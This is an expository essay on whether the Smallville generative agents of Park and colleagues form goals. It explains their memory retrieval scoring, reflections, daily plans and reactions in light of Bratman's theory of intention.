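# Do the Smallville agents form goals? Daily plans and reflections in the Generative Agents simulation

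## The Smallville experiment and the question about goals

Smallville is a simulated town whose 25 inhabitants act and speak through a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Researchers at Stanford University and Google built it. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the town, its software and a run that lasted two days of game time. The inhabitants got up, went to work, gossiped about an election and held a Valentine's Day party, after the researchers had planted the idea for the party in one of them. The software kept a file of plain English sentences for each inhabitant. The language model wrote most of these sentences, including the ones about what the inhabitant would do next. Suppose the model writes in the file of a student named Klaus Mueller that he will spend the morning on his research paper. Philosophers disagree about whether Klaus has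 then formed a goal, partly because "Klaus", "formed" and "goal" can each mean more than one thing.

### Models, prompts and language agents

A large language model is, strictly speaking, a mathematical function. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next (Shanahan, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, 2024). In an example from Maud van Lier and Gorka Muñoz-Gil's *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), a model given the words "A cat is" might give "an animal" a 90% chance and "cute" a 10% chance. To produce longer passages, a program picks a continuation, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

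The prompt is the text given to the model. It can contain a question, instructions or a description of a person. The output changes with the prompt, although the model itself stays the same.

Shanahan points out that a language model does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. One such system is a language agent, which combines a language model with stored text and a program that feeds the text back to the model and turns its output into actions. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a work on the moral standing of AI systems, lists the Smallville agents among its examples of language agents.

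Suppose the model produces a phrase saying, in effect, that Isabella Rodriguez is making espresso for a customer at Hobbs Cafe. The program then walks her figure to the counter, changes the coffee machine's status to "brewing coffee", and sends a description of the scene to every agent close enough to see it. It stores what each agent perceives as time-stamped sentences in that agent's file, which Park and colleagues call its memory stream, and includes a selection of these sentences in later prompts. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares a language agent's model to a cerebral cortex. The comparison helps if one remembers that all 25 agents in Smallville used the same cortex, a version of ChatGPT called gpt-3.5-turbo. Isabella's agent differed from her neighbours' mainly in the text in its file.

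### The town and its purpose

Smallville resembles The Sims, a video game about people's daily lives. It has a cafe, a bar, a park, a school, a dormitory, shops and houses. The researchers wrote one paragraph about each agent, and the program split it at the semicolons and stored each phrase as a memory. An agent's seed is text like this, which a person writes about the agent before the run starts.

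John Lin's seed makes him a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people and is always looking for ways to make it easier for his customers to get their medication. He lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and his son Eddy, a music student, and he thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. So the seed gave John a standing aim, as well as biographical facts, before he had done anything. Two agents also started with specific projects, Isabella with the party and Sam with a campaign to become mayor.

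Users could intervene while the town was running. They could set Isabella's stove on fire, or pose as a reporter and question an inhabitant. They could also speak as an inhabitant's "inner voice", which made the agent more likely to treat the message as a directive. When a user, speaking as John's inner voice, told him that he was going to run against Sam in the election, John decided to run and told his wife and son. In the two-day simulation, news of Sam's candidacy and of the party spread without user intervention.

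Park and colleagues wanted to create believable characters without the usual labour of game design. In a traditional game, a designer who wants a party has to script every guest's behaviour. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns a numerical reward, had removed the need for scripts in some games and produced superhuman players of StarCraft and Dota 2. But those games have a clear score, which an ordinary day in a small town lacks. The researchers proposed that a language model has absorbed enough writing about human behaviour to produce believable behaviour without scripts or a score, if it is given a suitable memory.

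The researchers' intended uses included game characters, practice partners for difficult conversations, and prototypes of social platforms, in which simulated users try out a forum before real ones arrive. In Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article for general readers, Joon Sung Park says he is more interested in social science than in games. He would like to simulate, for instance, how people in an online forum might respond to a measure against disinformation.

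Any goal that an earlier, scripted game character had was in the script its designer wrote. With a reinforcement learner, one can at least point to the reward. The Smallville agents had no script of that sort and no score to maximise during the run, so any goals they had must lie in the stored text together with what the model and the program did with it.

The study measured believability, or how convincing human judges found the agents' behaviour, partly by comparing the full system with versions that lacked some of its parts. It was not designed to find out whether the agents form goals. Park and colleagues place this measure in a tradition going back to Disney animation, in which a believable agent gives an illusion of life and appears to make its own decisions. Judges would give the same marks to an agent that wanted to hold a party and one that gave a flawless impression of wanting to.

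In a footnote, the researchers warn against reading too much into the agents' behaviour. They explain that describing agents as doing things or going to places is shorthand, liken the agents to animated Disney characters, and add that the behaviours "do not imply genuine agency". Anyone who thinks the agents have goals has to answer this warning, since it comes from the people who built them.

Still, the footnote gives no argument and doesn't define genuine agency. Taken literally, it denies only that one can infer agency from believable behaviour. There could be other reasons to attribute agency, such as the way the system works inside. It is also unclear how much agency the researchers mean to deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action distinguishes goal-directed activity from the "full-blooded" agency of human beings, who can reflect on their desires and identify with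 some of them. The footnote also uses the phrase "human-like agency", so it is natural to read it as ruling out the full-blooded kind but leaving open whether the agents engage in goal-directed activity.

The paper's vocabulary is no better as evidence that the agents do form goals. Park and colleagues write that Isabella starts with an "intent" and that each agent's summary covers its "main motivational drivers". These are convenient names for pieces of text, and whether the names are accurate is the question at issue.

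### Goals and intentions

The question is whether an agent has formed a goal when a statement that it will do something is added to the stored text.

In the least demanding sense, a goal is a state of affairs that a system is disposed to bring about. A thermostat has the goal, in this sense, of keeping a room at 20 degrees. Many people feel that this definition is too weak, and that the system must also represent the outcome to itself, take pleasure in the thought of it, or be conscious. Whether a goal requires any of these is part of the dispute about Smallville, so it would be a mistake to settle it by definition.

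Some further distinctions are easier to see in a human case. Suppose that Anna misses her brother, who lives in another city, and wants to spend time with him. This is a final goal, because she wants it for its own sake. Getting to his city is an instrumental goal, because she wants it only as a means of seeing him. If he offered to come to her instead, she would no longer want to make the trip.

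On Tuesday Anna decides to take the Saturday morning train. She now has an intention, a commitment to a course of action that settles what she will do and guides her further planning. She stops debating whether to go, looks up departure times, and turns down a Saturday lunch invitation that would clash. She may also wish she could spend Saturday in her garden, but that wish can last all week without leading to anything, since a wish does not settle what she will do.

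This account of intention comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Several philosophers had tried to reduce intentions to combinations of desires and beliefs. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman objects that people are "planning creatures" who frequently settle in advance on what they will do. Bratman (1987) develops the idea at book length, treating intentions as elements of partial plans, which serve as inputs to further reasoning. Intentions also concern what the person who has them will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention gives the example of intending to walk home. Anna can want her brother to recover from an illness, but she can only intend to do something about it.

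The plans stored in Smallville have the grammatical form of intentions. A typical entry gives a place, a starting time, a duration and an activity, such as reading and taking notes for a research paper, so it looks more like Anna's train journey than her wish about the garden. But this form is weak evidence of commitment, since a character in a novel can also announce what he will do on Saturday.

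A plan also differs from a goal, although van Lier and Muñoz-Gil write at one point of an agent's "plan (or goal)" as though the two were interchangeable. An agent's plan for the day lists activities and may not mention the goal, which is what those activities are for.

### Whether there is a goal, where it came from and whose it is

Much of the disagreement about Smallville becomes easier to follow once three questions are kept apart.

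One question is whether the agents have any goals at all. For a sentence about the future to count as a goal, it must at least affect what the system does, and it should keep doing so when circumstances change. Plans in a diary locked in a drawer don't meet this condition, because they have no effect on anything. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) makes the related point that a sentence stored in a language agent counts as a desire or a plan because of the role the architecture gives it.

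Checking for such a role is difficult. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that researchers have no established method for reliably attributing goals to systems that act. It proposes combining behavioural tests with an analysis of the model's internal representations, and it tests this approach on an agent navigating a grid, a much simpler world than a town. Park and colleagues report the agents' behaviour and stored text, but no analysis of the model's internals.

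If an agent has a goal, we can also ask whether the agent formed it or somebody supplied it. A human wrote the party into Isabella's seed, and a user's message made John a candidate. Klaus turned up at the party although nobody had written it into his seed. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil consider this difference important. They hold that every autonomous system pursues goals given to it by its designer, or by nature in the case of animals, but that an agent proper can also develop new ones. Their example is the capuchin monkey, which starts out wanting food, learns from its peers to crack things open with a stone, and may then try to crack open any object it finds.

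Some cases fall in between. When Isabella's agent invites a particular customer, no human has chosen that guest, but the invitation serves an aim that a human did choose. The agent may still have a goal of its own here, just as Anna's decision to take the train is hers even though she never chose to be fond of her brother.

The remaining question is whether the goal belongs to the model, the language agent or the character. The character is the person the simulation portrays. Isabella wants to hold a party in much the same sense that Hamlet wants revenge, which can be true even if the actor playing him has no desire for revenge. Everyone in the debate can accept that characters have goals in this sense.

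The goals are unlikely to belong to the model, because the same gpt-3.5-turbo wrote the lines of both Sam, who wants to be mayor, and Tom Moreno, who told Isabella that he did not like Sam and thought him out of touch. No single attitude to Sam's campaign fits both. One explanation, from *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), is that a model starts with no commitment to a particular set of beliefs, and the context it receives constrains the beliefs, desires and intentions of a hypothetical author. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Shanahan and two co-authors, goes further and denies that the underlying simulator has any goals of its own, but allows that a character it plays can appear to have them.

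That leaves the language agent, which for Isabella is the model, her file and the program that connects them. It is a better candidate than the model alone because it lasts through both days and contains the sentences that distinguish her from Tom. Shanahan's more recent paper gives some support to treating the agent separately from the model. He argues that we can gradually use a word like "belief" with less caution as designers add capabilities to a bare model, such as control of a figure in a game-like world. The Smallville agents have such figures, although they perceive their surroundings only as written descriptions. In any case, a person can consistently hold that the model has no goals and that the language agent built around it does.

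Three views of the Smallville agents can be tested against the record. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend the view that the stored sentences function as beliefs and desires, so the language agents have goals and form new ones as they plan. The second view is that the text and behaviour only portray people with goals. It draws support from *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, in which Bradley (2025) doubts that language agents have beliefs and desires of the relevant sort. The third view is that the agents derive instrumental goals, such as inviting a certain guest, but originate no final goals, which all come from the seed, from users or from the human writing the model was trained on.

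## How memories are retrieved and turned into reflections

All three views are about sentences in an agent's file, which can affect what the agent does only when the program copies them into a prompt. Isabella's file could hold one line about her party among hundreds about pastries and refrigerators, and that line would have no effect unless the program selected it. The model also uses selected sentences to write new ones, called reflections.

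### The memory stream

Each record in the memory stream contains a description in plain English, the time it was created and the time it was last accessed. In *Architecting Generative Agents*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Park (2024) shows a few records from Isabella's stream, all stamped 22:48:20 on 13 February 2023. They describe Maria chatting with Klaus, an empty chair, and Giorgio playing the piano. The description of Giorgio appears three times.

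The most basic kind of record is an observation, which describes an event that the agent perceives. Agents perceive their own behaviour as well as other people and objects. Park and colleagues give four observations that Isabella might collect at work: she is setting out the pastries, Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test over coffee, the two of them are talking about the party, and the refrigerator is empty. The records of Isabella's own actions are also in the third person.

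The same list holds the phrases from the seed description, the reflections and the plans. A single prompt can therefore include, all as ordinary sentences, something a researcher wrote, something the agent saw and something the model inferred.

The program couldn't give the model the full memory stream because it did not fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Park and colleagues add that so much text can distract the model. Summarising everything didn't work well either. When they asked Isabella's agent what she was passionate about these days, a summary of all her experiences led to a vague answer about collaborating on projects and keeping the cafe clean and organised. A selection of relevant records led to an answer about making people feel welcome and planning events such as the Valentine's Day party. So whether Isabella's agent talks about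 her party can depend on which records the program selects.

### The retrieval score

To make its selection, the program scores every record for recency, importance and relevance.

A record's recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved it. An invitation from yesterday therefore counts as recent if the program retrieved it five minutes ago.

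When the program creates a memory record, the model rates its importance as a whole number from 1 to 10. The program prompts the model to rate how poignant the memory is likely to be, where 1 is purely mundane, like brushing one's teeth, and 10 is extremely poignant, like a break-up or a college acceptance. The model gave cleaning up the room a 2 and asking your crush out on a date an 8.

Relevance is how close a record is in meaning to a query, which is a text that describes the current situation or asks a question. The program uses a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the two embeddings by cosine similarity. If each list is pictured as an arrow, this is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To calculate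 it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the arrows' lengths. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0.

These three quantities have different ranges, so the program rescales each of them to run from 0 to 1. The record with the lowest value gets 0, the record with the highest gets 1, and the others fall in between in proportion:

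scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The retrieval score is a weighted sum of the scaled values. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1, which leaves

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program then puts the top-scoring records into the prompt, as many as fit.

Suppose an agent's stream contains only three records, and the query is about Valentine's Day. The program last accessed a party invitation 20 hours ago, a talk about the election 10 hours ago and a record of breakfast one hour ago. Each cell of the table shows the raw value followed by the scaled value.

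| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party invitation | 0.905 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 0.8 → 1 | 2.0 |
| Election talk | 0.951 → 0.51 | 5 → 0.8 | 0.5 → 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Breakfast | 0.995 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.3 → 0 | 1.0 |

The invitation wins although it has gone longest without being accessed.

Scaling has a large effect on these scores. Raw recency falls so slowly that a record not accessed for 48 hours, the length of the whole run, would still have a value of about 0.79. The invitation and the breakfast differ in recency by only 0.09 before scaling, but by 1 after it. Scaling also makes a record's score depend on the other records being scored. Suppose we add a fourth record, a trivial fact that the program last accessed 48 hours ago, with importance 1 and similarity 0.3. The invitation is no longer the least recently accessed record, so its scaled recency rises from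 0 to 0.57 and its score from 2.0 to about 2.6.

Retrieving a record makes it count as recent, so the program is more likely to retrieve it again. If only the invitation fits into the prompt in the earlier example, it will be the most recent of the three records, as well as the most important and the most relevant, when the program runs the same query an hour later. It will then score 3, the maximum, while the election talk drops to 1.2. This looks a little like being preoccupied with a party, though the same thing would happen to a memorable remark about the weather if the queries kept touching on the weather.

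None of the three terms measures whether a record bears on something the agent is trying to achieve. Importance measures how poignant or mundane a record is, so a break-up can score high without furthering any aim, and buying tape can score low even when a party's decorations depend on it. An aim can still affect retrieval if the query concerns it. In an example from Park and colleagues, the query is a question to Isabella about what she is looking forward to the most. Records about ordering decorations and researching ideas for the party rank highly, and the model answers that she is looking forward to the party.

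Most systems that retrieve memories still use this score, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a survey of memory systems for agents. *MEMOIR* (2026) objects that the importance rating is static. If the model gave a low rating to a casual mention of a party, the rating would stay low even if the party became the main event of the week. *Learn to Memorize* (2025) objects that experts set the weights by hand, and proposes learning from data how to adjust them to the situation. These engineering objections have some bearing on the question of goals, because if the stored sentences are an agent's desires, the researchers' choice of weights helped to settle which desires were active at any given moment.

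Retrieval also failed at times. Rajiv Patel, a painter, had heard about Sam's candidacy, but he told an interviewer that he hadn't been following the election too closely. Tom Moreno gave a stranger answer when asked about Isabella's party. He said he wasn't sure there was one, but he remembered needing to discuss the election with her at the party, if it was happening. Someone who intends to talk politics at a party normally believes that there will be a party. Tom's memory held a record of hearing about the party and a record of what he was going to do there, but the program retrieved only the second for the interview prompt.

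Even when retrieval succeeds, the retrieved memories don't fully determine what the model writes. Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*. Park and colleagues attribute this to the model's knowledge of the 18th-century economist of the same name. So a Smallville agent's behaviour draws on the model's training as well as on the agent's stored memories, and an observer can't always tell which of them a given remark came from.

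### How the model writes reflections

Observations alone are a poor basis for some decisions. Park and colleagues asked Klaus's agent which of his acquaintances he would choose to spend an hour with. With access only to observations, the agent chose Wolfgang, a neighbour in his dormitory, because Klaus had interacted with him most often, even though the two only ever saw each other in passing. To give a better answer, the agent had to generalise from its observations that Klaus is passionate about research and that Maria, who puts a lot of effort into her own research, shares this interest. With reflections like these in its memory stream, the agent chose Maria.

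The program starts a round of reflection when the importance ratings of the latest events add up to more than 150. Passing that threshold takes about 75 events rated 2 but only 19 rated 8, so an agent reflects sooner when its morning is eventful. In practice, the agents reflected two or three times a day.

First the program gives the model the agent's 100 most recent records and prompts it for the "3 most salient high-level questions" that one can answer from them. Klaus's records included reading a book on gentrification, talking to a librarian about his research project and noticing an unoccupied desk at the library. The model generated questions such as what topic Klaus is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria is.

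The program then treats each question as a query and uses the score described above to choose which records to retrieve. The search can go back further than the latest 100 records, and Park notes in his lecture that it can return plans and earlier reflections as well as observations.

Finally, the program prompts the model with a numbered list of the retrieved statements and the question "What 5 high-level insights can you infer from the above statements?" The prompt includes a sample format in which each insight is followed by the numbers of the statements that support it. One insight about Klaus was that he is dedicated to his research on gentrification, for which the model cited statements 1, 2, 8 and 15. The program stores each insight in the memory stream as a new record, with pointers to the records it cites.

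This description doesn't make it entirely clear how many reflections an agent accumulates. *LLMs Get a Life*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the procedure as producing five insights for each of the three questions. At two or three rounds a day, that would be 60 to 90 reflections per agent over the two days. If the model writes only five insights per round, the total would be 20 to 30.

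### Klaus Mueller's reflection tree

Once a reflection is in the memory stream, the model can cite it as evidence for another reflection. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a reflection tree for Klaus. The leaves are observations, the statements become more abstract towards the top, and the final statement is that Klaus is highly dedicated to his research.

The prompt about insights shows part of such a tree. Statement 1 is that Klaus is writing a research paper, which anyone watching him could observe. Statement 2, that he enjoys reading a book on gentrification, is an earlier reflection that presumably rests on records of him reading the book. The insight about his dedication cites both statements, but not statement 3, which describes a conversation with Ayesha Khan about exercise.

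Each level of this tree goes beyond the one below it. A camera in the library could have recorded that Klaus was reading, but not that he was enjoying himself, and someone who enjoys a book on gentrification need not be dedicated to researching the subject. *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2023) treats reflection as a kind of summarising, in which the three questions are an extreme summary of the latest 100 records and the insights are summaries with citations. This describes the questions well, but the insights do more than summarise. A summary of Klaus's afternoon would say that he read and wrote for four hours. Calling him dedicated offers an explanation, which might be wrong, since students also read and write for hours when they have a deadline.

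In Smallville, Klaus's figure sat at its desk because the program was carrying out a plan that the model had written earlier. The model then inferred a motive from this behaviour, as a stranger in the library might have. But the model's inference was saved in Klaus's own file, where it could make further research more likely. The inference could therefore create a disposition that Klaus didn't have before. Whether that would give him a new goal or just restate an old one depends on what his seed description already contained.

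Park and colleagues describe no step that checks whether the cited records support an insight. When the program includes an old reflection in a new prompt, it lists the reflection alongside observations without marking it as an inference. In Klaus's list, the claim that he enjoys his book looks just as factual as the claim that he is writing a paper.

In the first reflection prompt, the researchers ask the language model for questions that the records can answer. In the second, they ask for insights it can infer from those records. They don't ask about goals in either prompt, such as what Klaus wants to achieve or what he ought to do next, so any goals that reflection produces in Smallville are a by-product.

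Reflection might produce something like a desire, since the model chooses the questions and nobody told it to ask what Klaus is passionate about. In another example, from Park's lecture, Isabella states in a reflection that she enjoys organising events and making people feel welcome. This is close to stating a desire, but it isn't an intention, just as being fond of someone isn't.

### The summary at the head of later prompts

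Reflections influence an agent's daily plan mainly through a single paragraph that Park and colleagues call the agent's summary description. The program places this paragraph at the top of many prompts, including the one for the plan.

To write the paragraph that summarizes an agent, the program runs three retrievals, with queries about the agent's core characteristics, his current daily occupation and how he feels about his recent progress in life. For each query, the model condenses the retrieved records, which can be seed phrases, observations, plans or reflections, into a short description. The program adds the three descriptions to the agent's name, age and traits, and caches the result for reuse. It rewrites the paragraph at regular intervals, so a new reflection may not appear there for a while.

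Eddy Lin's summary describes him as 19, friendly, outgoing and hospitable. He is a student of music theory and composition who enjoys trying out different styles of music and is "always looking for ways to expand his knowledge". The researchers had used the phrase "always looking for ways" in the seed for Eddy's father, John. Eddy's version may well have come from his own seed too, and the model may have only repeated it.

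The summary then describes Eddy as excited about his new composition but wanting to dedicate more hours in the day to it. This sentence probably answers the query about his recent progress, but it also explicitly states a want. Park and colleagues at one point describe the paragraph as a summary of the agent's "overall goals and disposition", though none of the three queries is about wants or goals. Any goals in the paragraph are there because they happened to be in the retrieved records or because the model added them while condensing.

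A reflection can be left out of the agent's summary at two points. The reflection about Klaus's dedication to his research would probably score well on the query about his core characteristics, because it is close to the query in meaning. But it would have to rank high enough among the other records in his stream to be retrieved, and the model would then have to keep it when condensing the retrieved records. The agent's name, age and traits don't go through this selection, so Eddy is described as friendly, outgoing and hospitable in every prompt that contains his summary, whatever his recent experiences. The seed phrases do go through it. Park and colleagues call them starting points, and expect the summary and the agent's behaviour to evolve as newer records fill the stream.

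Reflections can also reach prompts in other ways. The prompt for the daily plan includes a summary of the previous day. Feng and colleagues point out that the original paper doesn't explain how the program produces this summary, and they assume that the program retrieves records about the previous day's plan. Reflections can reach the prompt for an agent's reactions more directly. When John sees Eddy walking in the garden, the program retrieves records about their relationship and about what Eddy is doing. The model condenses these into a few lines, which the program adds below the summary of John before asking the model whether he should react.

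For the daily plan, though, the model gets its information about who the agent is from the summary description. Eddy's wish to spend more hours on his composition appears near the top of the prompt for his 13 February plan, and the model's plan sets aside one to five in the afternoon for it.

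## How a day's plan is written, broken down and revised

A language model can usually suggest something sensible for a person to do at a given moment, but suggestions made half an hour apart may not make sense together. Park and colleagues give the example of Klaus. If each prompt contains his background, the time and the question of what he ought to do now, Klaus eats lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1.

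Each answer is reasonable on its own, since all three are normal times for lunch. The model repeats lunch partly because the prompt leaves out the earlier ones, and a record of the first would probably have prevented the second. But that record wouldn't have made the afternoon's activities into a coherent plan. The model could still send Klaus to the library at 12:30, to the park at 1 and back to the library at 1:30, with a good reason each time.

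The model writes a plan in advance, which the program stores and then carries out. With a plan, Klaus reads over lunch at Hobbs Cafe at 12, works on his research paper in the library at 1, and takes a break at 3 for a walk in the park.

### Eddy's outline for 13 February

The model writes each plan from the top down, starting with a rough outline of the day. The prompt for Eddy Lin's outline begins with his summary description, a cached paragraph that mentions his composition and his wish to spend more hours on it. It then lists what Eddy did the day before, from his morning routine at 7 am to getting ready for bed around 10 pm. Finally, it gives the new date and ends with the start of another list: "Here is Eddy's plan today in broad strokes: 1)".

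The model continues the text as it would any other. It writes that Eddy will wake up and complete his morning routine at 8 am, and go to Oak Hill College for classes starting at 10. The fifth item is work on his new composition from 1 to 5 pm. Eddy will then have dinner at 5:30, finish his school assignments and go to bed by 11. Such outlines have five to eight items.

Some of these items come from the prompt. The classes and the composition are in the summary description. The previous day's list provides a pattern of numbered activities with times running from morning to night, but the model didn't just copy it, since Eddy now gets up an hour later. The summary mentions that Eddy wants more hours for his composition but gives no number, so the model had to supply one.

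The prompt introduces Eddy's plan as a biographer might, and the model fills it in. It includes no question about what Eddy wants to do or what would be best for him. A reader who came across the same line in a novel would also expect a list to follow. This fits the view that the text only portrays someone with goals, but it doesn't establish that view, because how a sentence was written doesn't determine what effect it has once it is in the file.

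Isabella's plan for Valentine's Day shows how an aim in the prompt can shape a whole day. *Hands-on LLM-based Agents* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial that explains the architecture of Park and colleagues, reconstructs such a plan. The prompt describes Isabella as currently filled with excitement about the party and confident that it will be a great success. It also supplies the first item of the plan, waking up at 6 am. In the rest of the plan, Isabella reviews the final details for the party over breakfast at 7 and opens the cafe at 8. At 11 pm she cleans up with the staff and reflects on the success of the event.

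This is a teaching example, not a log of the original run. The last item includes the party's success in the plan for the day. A human host might plan to clean up afterward and perhaps think about how the party went, but she would not normally write that morning that it had succeeded. The model's input said that Isabella was confident of success, and the model wrote an ending to match, as one would expect from a program continuing a story about her.

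### Plans as memories

The program saves the outline in the agent's memory stream. One of Klaus's plan entries has him reading and taking notes for 180 minutes from 9 am on 12 February 2023, at the desk in his room in the college dormitory. The entry lists the building, the room and the piece of furniture, which the program uses to place his figure.

Plans also help an agent answer questions about the future, because the program can retrieve them like any other memory. When an interviewer asked Klaus's agent what he would be doing at 6 pm, it answered that he would be working on his research paper in the library. It said that at 10 pm he would "probably" be studying for the paper.

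A plan in Smallville is both a schedule that the program carries out and a piece of text that can influence what the model writes about other matters. A calendar app also does something like carrying out a schedule, since it can set off an alarm at the right time, but nobody would conclude from this that the app intends to do what is scheduled.

### From hours to minutes

The outline of a day is too coarse to animate, so the program has the model break each item into hour-long pieces, and then break those into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. Park and colleagues call this recursive decomposition, because the model applies the same operation to its own results. They note that it would be unrealistic for an artist to sit in one spot and paint for four hours without moving. A believable artist gathers materials, mixes paint, takes breaks and cleans up.

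For Eddy's four hours of composing, the first round has him brainstorm at 1 pm and take a quick break at 4 pm to recharge his creative energy before reviewing and polishing the piece. In the second round, the model splits the hour from 4 pm into smaller actions, including a light snack at 4:00 ("such as a piece of fruit, a granola bar, or some nuts"), a short walk around his workspace at 4:05, and a few minutes of cleaning it up at 4:50.

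The program prepares only an outline of the day in advance and breaks down the near future just in time, because plans are likely to change during the day. If Eddy is awake from 8 am to 11 pm, a complete breakdown would contain between 60 and 180 short actions, and a conversation at 10 am could make most of them useless. This waste would have been expensive, since running 25 agents for two game days already cost thousands of dollars in model fees and took several real days.

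So when Eddy got up, he had not yet planned his walk. The only afternoon entry in his file was to work on his composition from 1 to 5. This resembles human planning as Bratman describes it, in which people settle on partial plans and fill in the details later. For example, Anna can decide on Tuesday to take the Saturday train without deciding what to eat on the way.

Only some of the smaller actions in the breakdown are instrumental goals that serve Eddy's composing. Brainstorming helps him compose, and the snack and the walk are supposed to restore his energy. But tidying his desk at 4:50 does little for the composition. It is on the list because the procedure divides up a stretch of time and has to include everything Eddy does in it.

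An example in Park's lecture comes closer to means-end reasoning. Isabella has a plan to decorate the cafe later in the afternoon, and her current action is to head to the grocery store to buy supplies for the party. The trip takes place earlier and somewhere else, so it isn't a smaller part of decorating the cafe, and it makes sense only because she will need the supplies.

### Finding a place for an action

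Before Eddy can take his walk, the program has to choose where he should go. It stores the town as a tree in which the town contains buildings, buildings contain rooms and rooms contain objects. Each agent has its own copy of part of this tree, which at first covers the agent's home, workplace and usual shops. The program adds areas as the agent sees them. If something in a building changes after an agent leaves, the agent's copy stays out of date until the agent returns.

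Eddy's plan calls for "a short walk around his workspace". The program describes his part of the tree in a prompt and has the language model choose an area for the walk. Eddy is at the desk in his bedroom, and he knows of his family's house, Johnson Park, Hobbs Cafe, the pub and two shops. The prompt includes an instruction to prefer the current area if the activity is possible there, and the model picks the house. The program then repeats the step for the areas inside the house until it arrives at the garden, and a standard video game path-finding algorithm moves Eddy's figure there.

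The model sometimes chose odd places for the agents to go. Many agents at first had lunch at the cafe, but some switched to a nearby bar after learning about it, although the researchers had meant the bar for evening get-togethers. A few agents entered shops after they had closed at around 5 pm. Others walked into an occupied dormitory bathroom, because such bathrooms usually have room for several people and the description didn't say that this one was for one person. Park and colleagues expect that better descriptions, such as "one-person bathroom", would fix problems like this last one.

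The agents who went to the bar for lunch are the more interesting case for anyone looking for goals. If a person started going to a bar for lunch every day, her friends would look for a reason, such as the company or the beer. In Smallville, learning about more places was enough to change where the agents went, and their plans could still have listed only "lunch".

### John sees Eddy in the garden

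An agent that followed its plan whatever happened would not be believable for long. At each time step, the program therefore stores what the agent perceives and uses the model to decide whether the agent should continue with its plan or react. Most observations don't change the plan. For example, a painter who sees the easel in front of her will normally keep painting.

At 4:56 pm on 13 February, John is home early from work and sees Eddy taking a short walk. Eddy's published plan had put the walk at 4:05 and the tidying at 4:50, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The prompt contains John's summary description, the time, his status and the observation. It also includes a few lines from John's memories, which record that Eddy is his son, has been working on a composition for his class, and likes to walk around the garden when he is thinking about or listening to music. The prompt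 ends with the question of whether John should react and, if so, what reaction would be appropriate. The model's output is that John could ask Eddy about the composition.

John may have known about the project from an earlier conversation. On the morning that Park and colleagues describe, Eddy tells him that he is working on a composition due this week and is having a lot of fun with it. John repeats some of this to Mei after Eddy leaves. The stored conversation can influence John's behaviour many hours later, even if he has no plan to follow it up.

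The model is prompted for an appropriate reaction, but the prompt doesn't mention what John is trying to achieve. As printed, it doesn't list his plans for the rest of the day either. Anna turned down a lunch invitation because she saw that it clashed with her train. The model could detect a clash between John's plans and a chat in the garden only if those plans appeared in his summary description or among the retrieved memories.

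Once the model has proposed a reaction, the program regenerates John's plan for the rest of the day. Park and colleagues mention revising only the parts that need it as a possible improvement. They don't print the prompt for this step, so it is unclear how much of the old plan it includes. After a chat in the garden, an evening appointment may remain in the plan only because the model writes it again.

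If the reaction involves another agent, the program also generates a conversation. The model writes John's first line from his memories of Eddy and his intention to ask about the composition, and John asks how it is coming along. Eddy's agent treats this as a new event and decides whether to respond. The program retrieves Eddy's memories of his father and of the subject John has raised, and gives the model a summary of them and the conversation so far. The agents take turns this way until one decides to end the conversation.

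Eddy replies that it is going well and that he has been taking walks around the garden to clear his head and get some inspiration. This explanation agrees rather well with his plan, in which the walk was part of a break to recharge his creative energy, but the printed prompt for his reply doesn't contain that part of the plan. It contains his status, "taking a short walk", and some facts about John. The model could have composed a plausible reason on the spot, just as it inferred Klaus's dedication from his hours at the desk. Agreement between an agent's plan and its later explanation is therefore weaker evidence of a persisting aim than if the explanation had drawn on the plan.

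Reactions can also introduce aims that were in no earlier plan. When a user changed the state of Isabella's shower to "leaking water", her agent collected tools from the living room and tried to fix it. The model generated both the repair and the detour to fetch the tools, which is a means to the repair in the ordinary sense.

An invitation can also enter an agent's plan through a reaction, which makes the model rewrite the rest of that day. If the party is the following day, the invitation has to affect the next morning's outline as well. The published prompt for that outline could include it only in the agent's summary description or in the account of the previous day. Four of the agents who heard about Isabella's party but did not attend said in interviews that they were interested, but they had not planned to come. Their memory records contained the conversation in which they heard about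 the party. That conversation may not have reached the prompt for their plans, or the model may have planned something else despite it.

### What the program fixes and what the model chooses

The code that Park and colleagues released calls the same functions in the same order for every agent at every step: perceive, retrieve, plan, reflect and execute. A call may produce nothing new, and most calls to the reflection function don't produce a reflection. Because reflection comes after planning, a new reflection can influence the agent's plans only from the next step on.

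The division of labour between the program and the model looks like this:

| Stage | Fixed by the program | Chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | That the agent gets a plan for the day | The activities and most of their times |
| Breakdown | Hour-long pieces, then 5 to 15 minutes | What the agent does in each piece |
| Place | A choice among areas the agent knows | Which area suits the action |
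| Reaction | That the question comes up at each step | Whether to react, and how |
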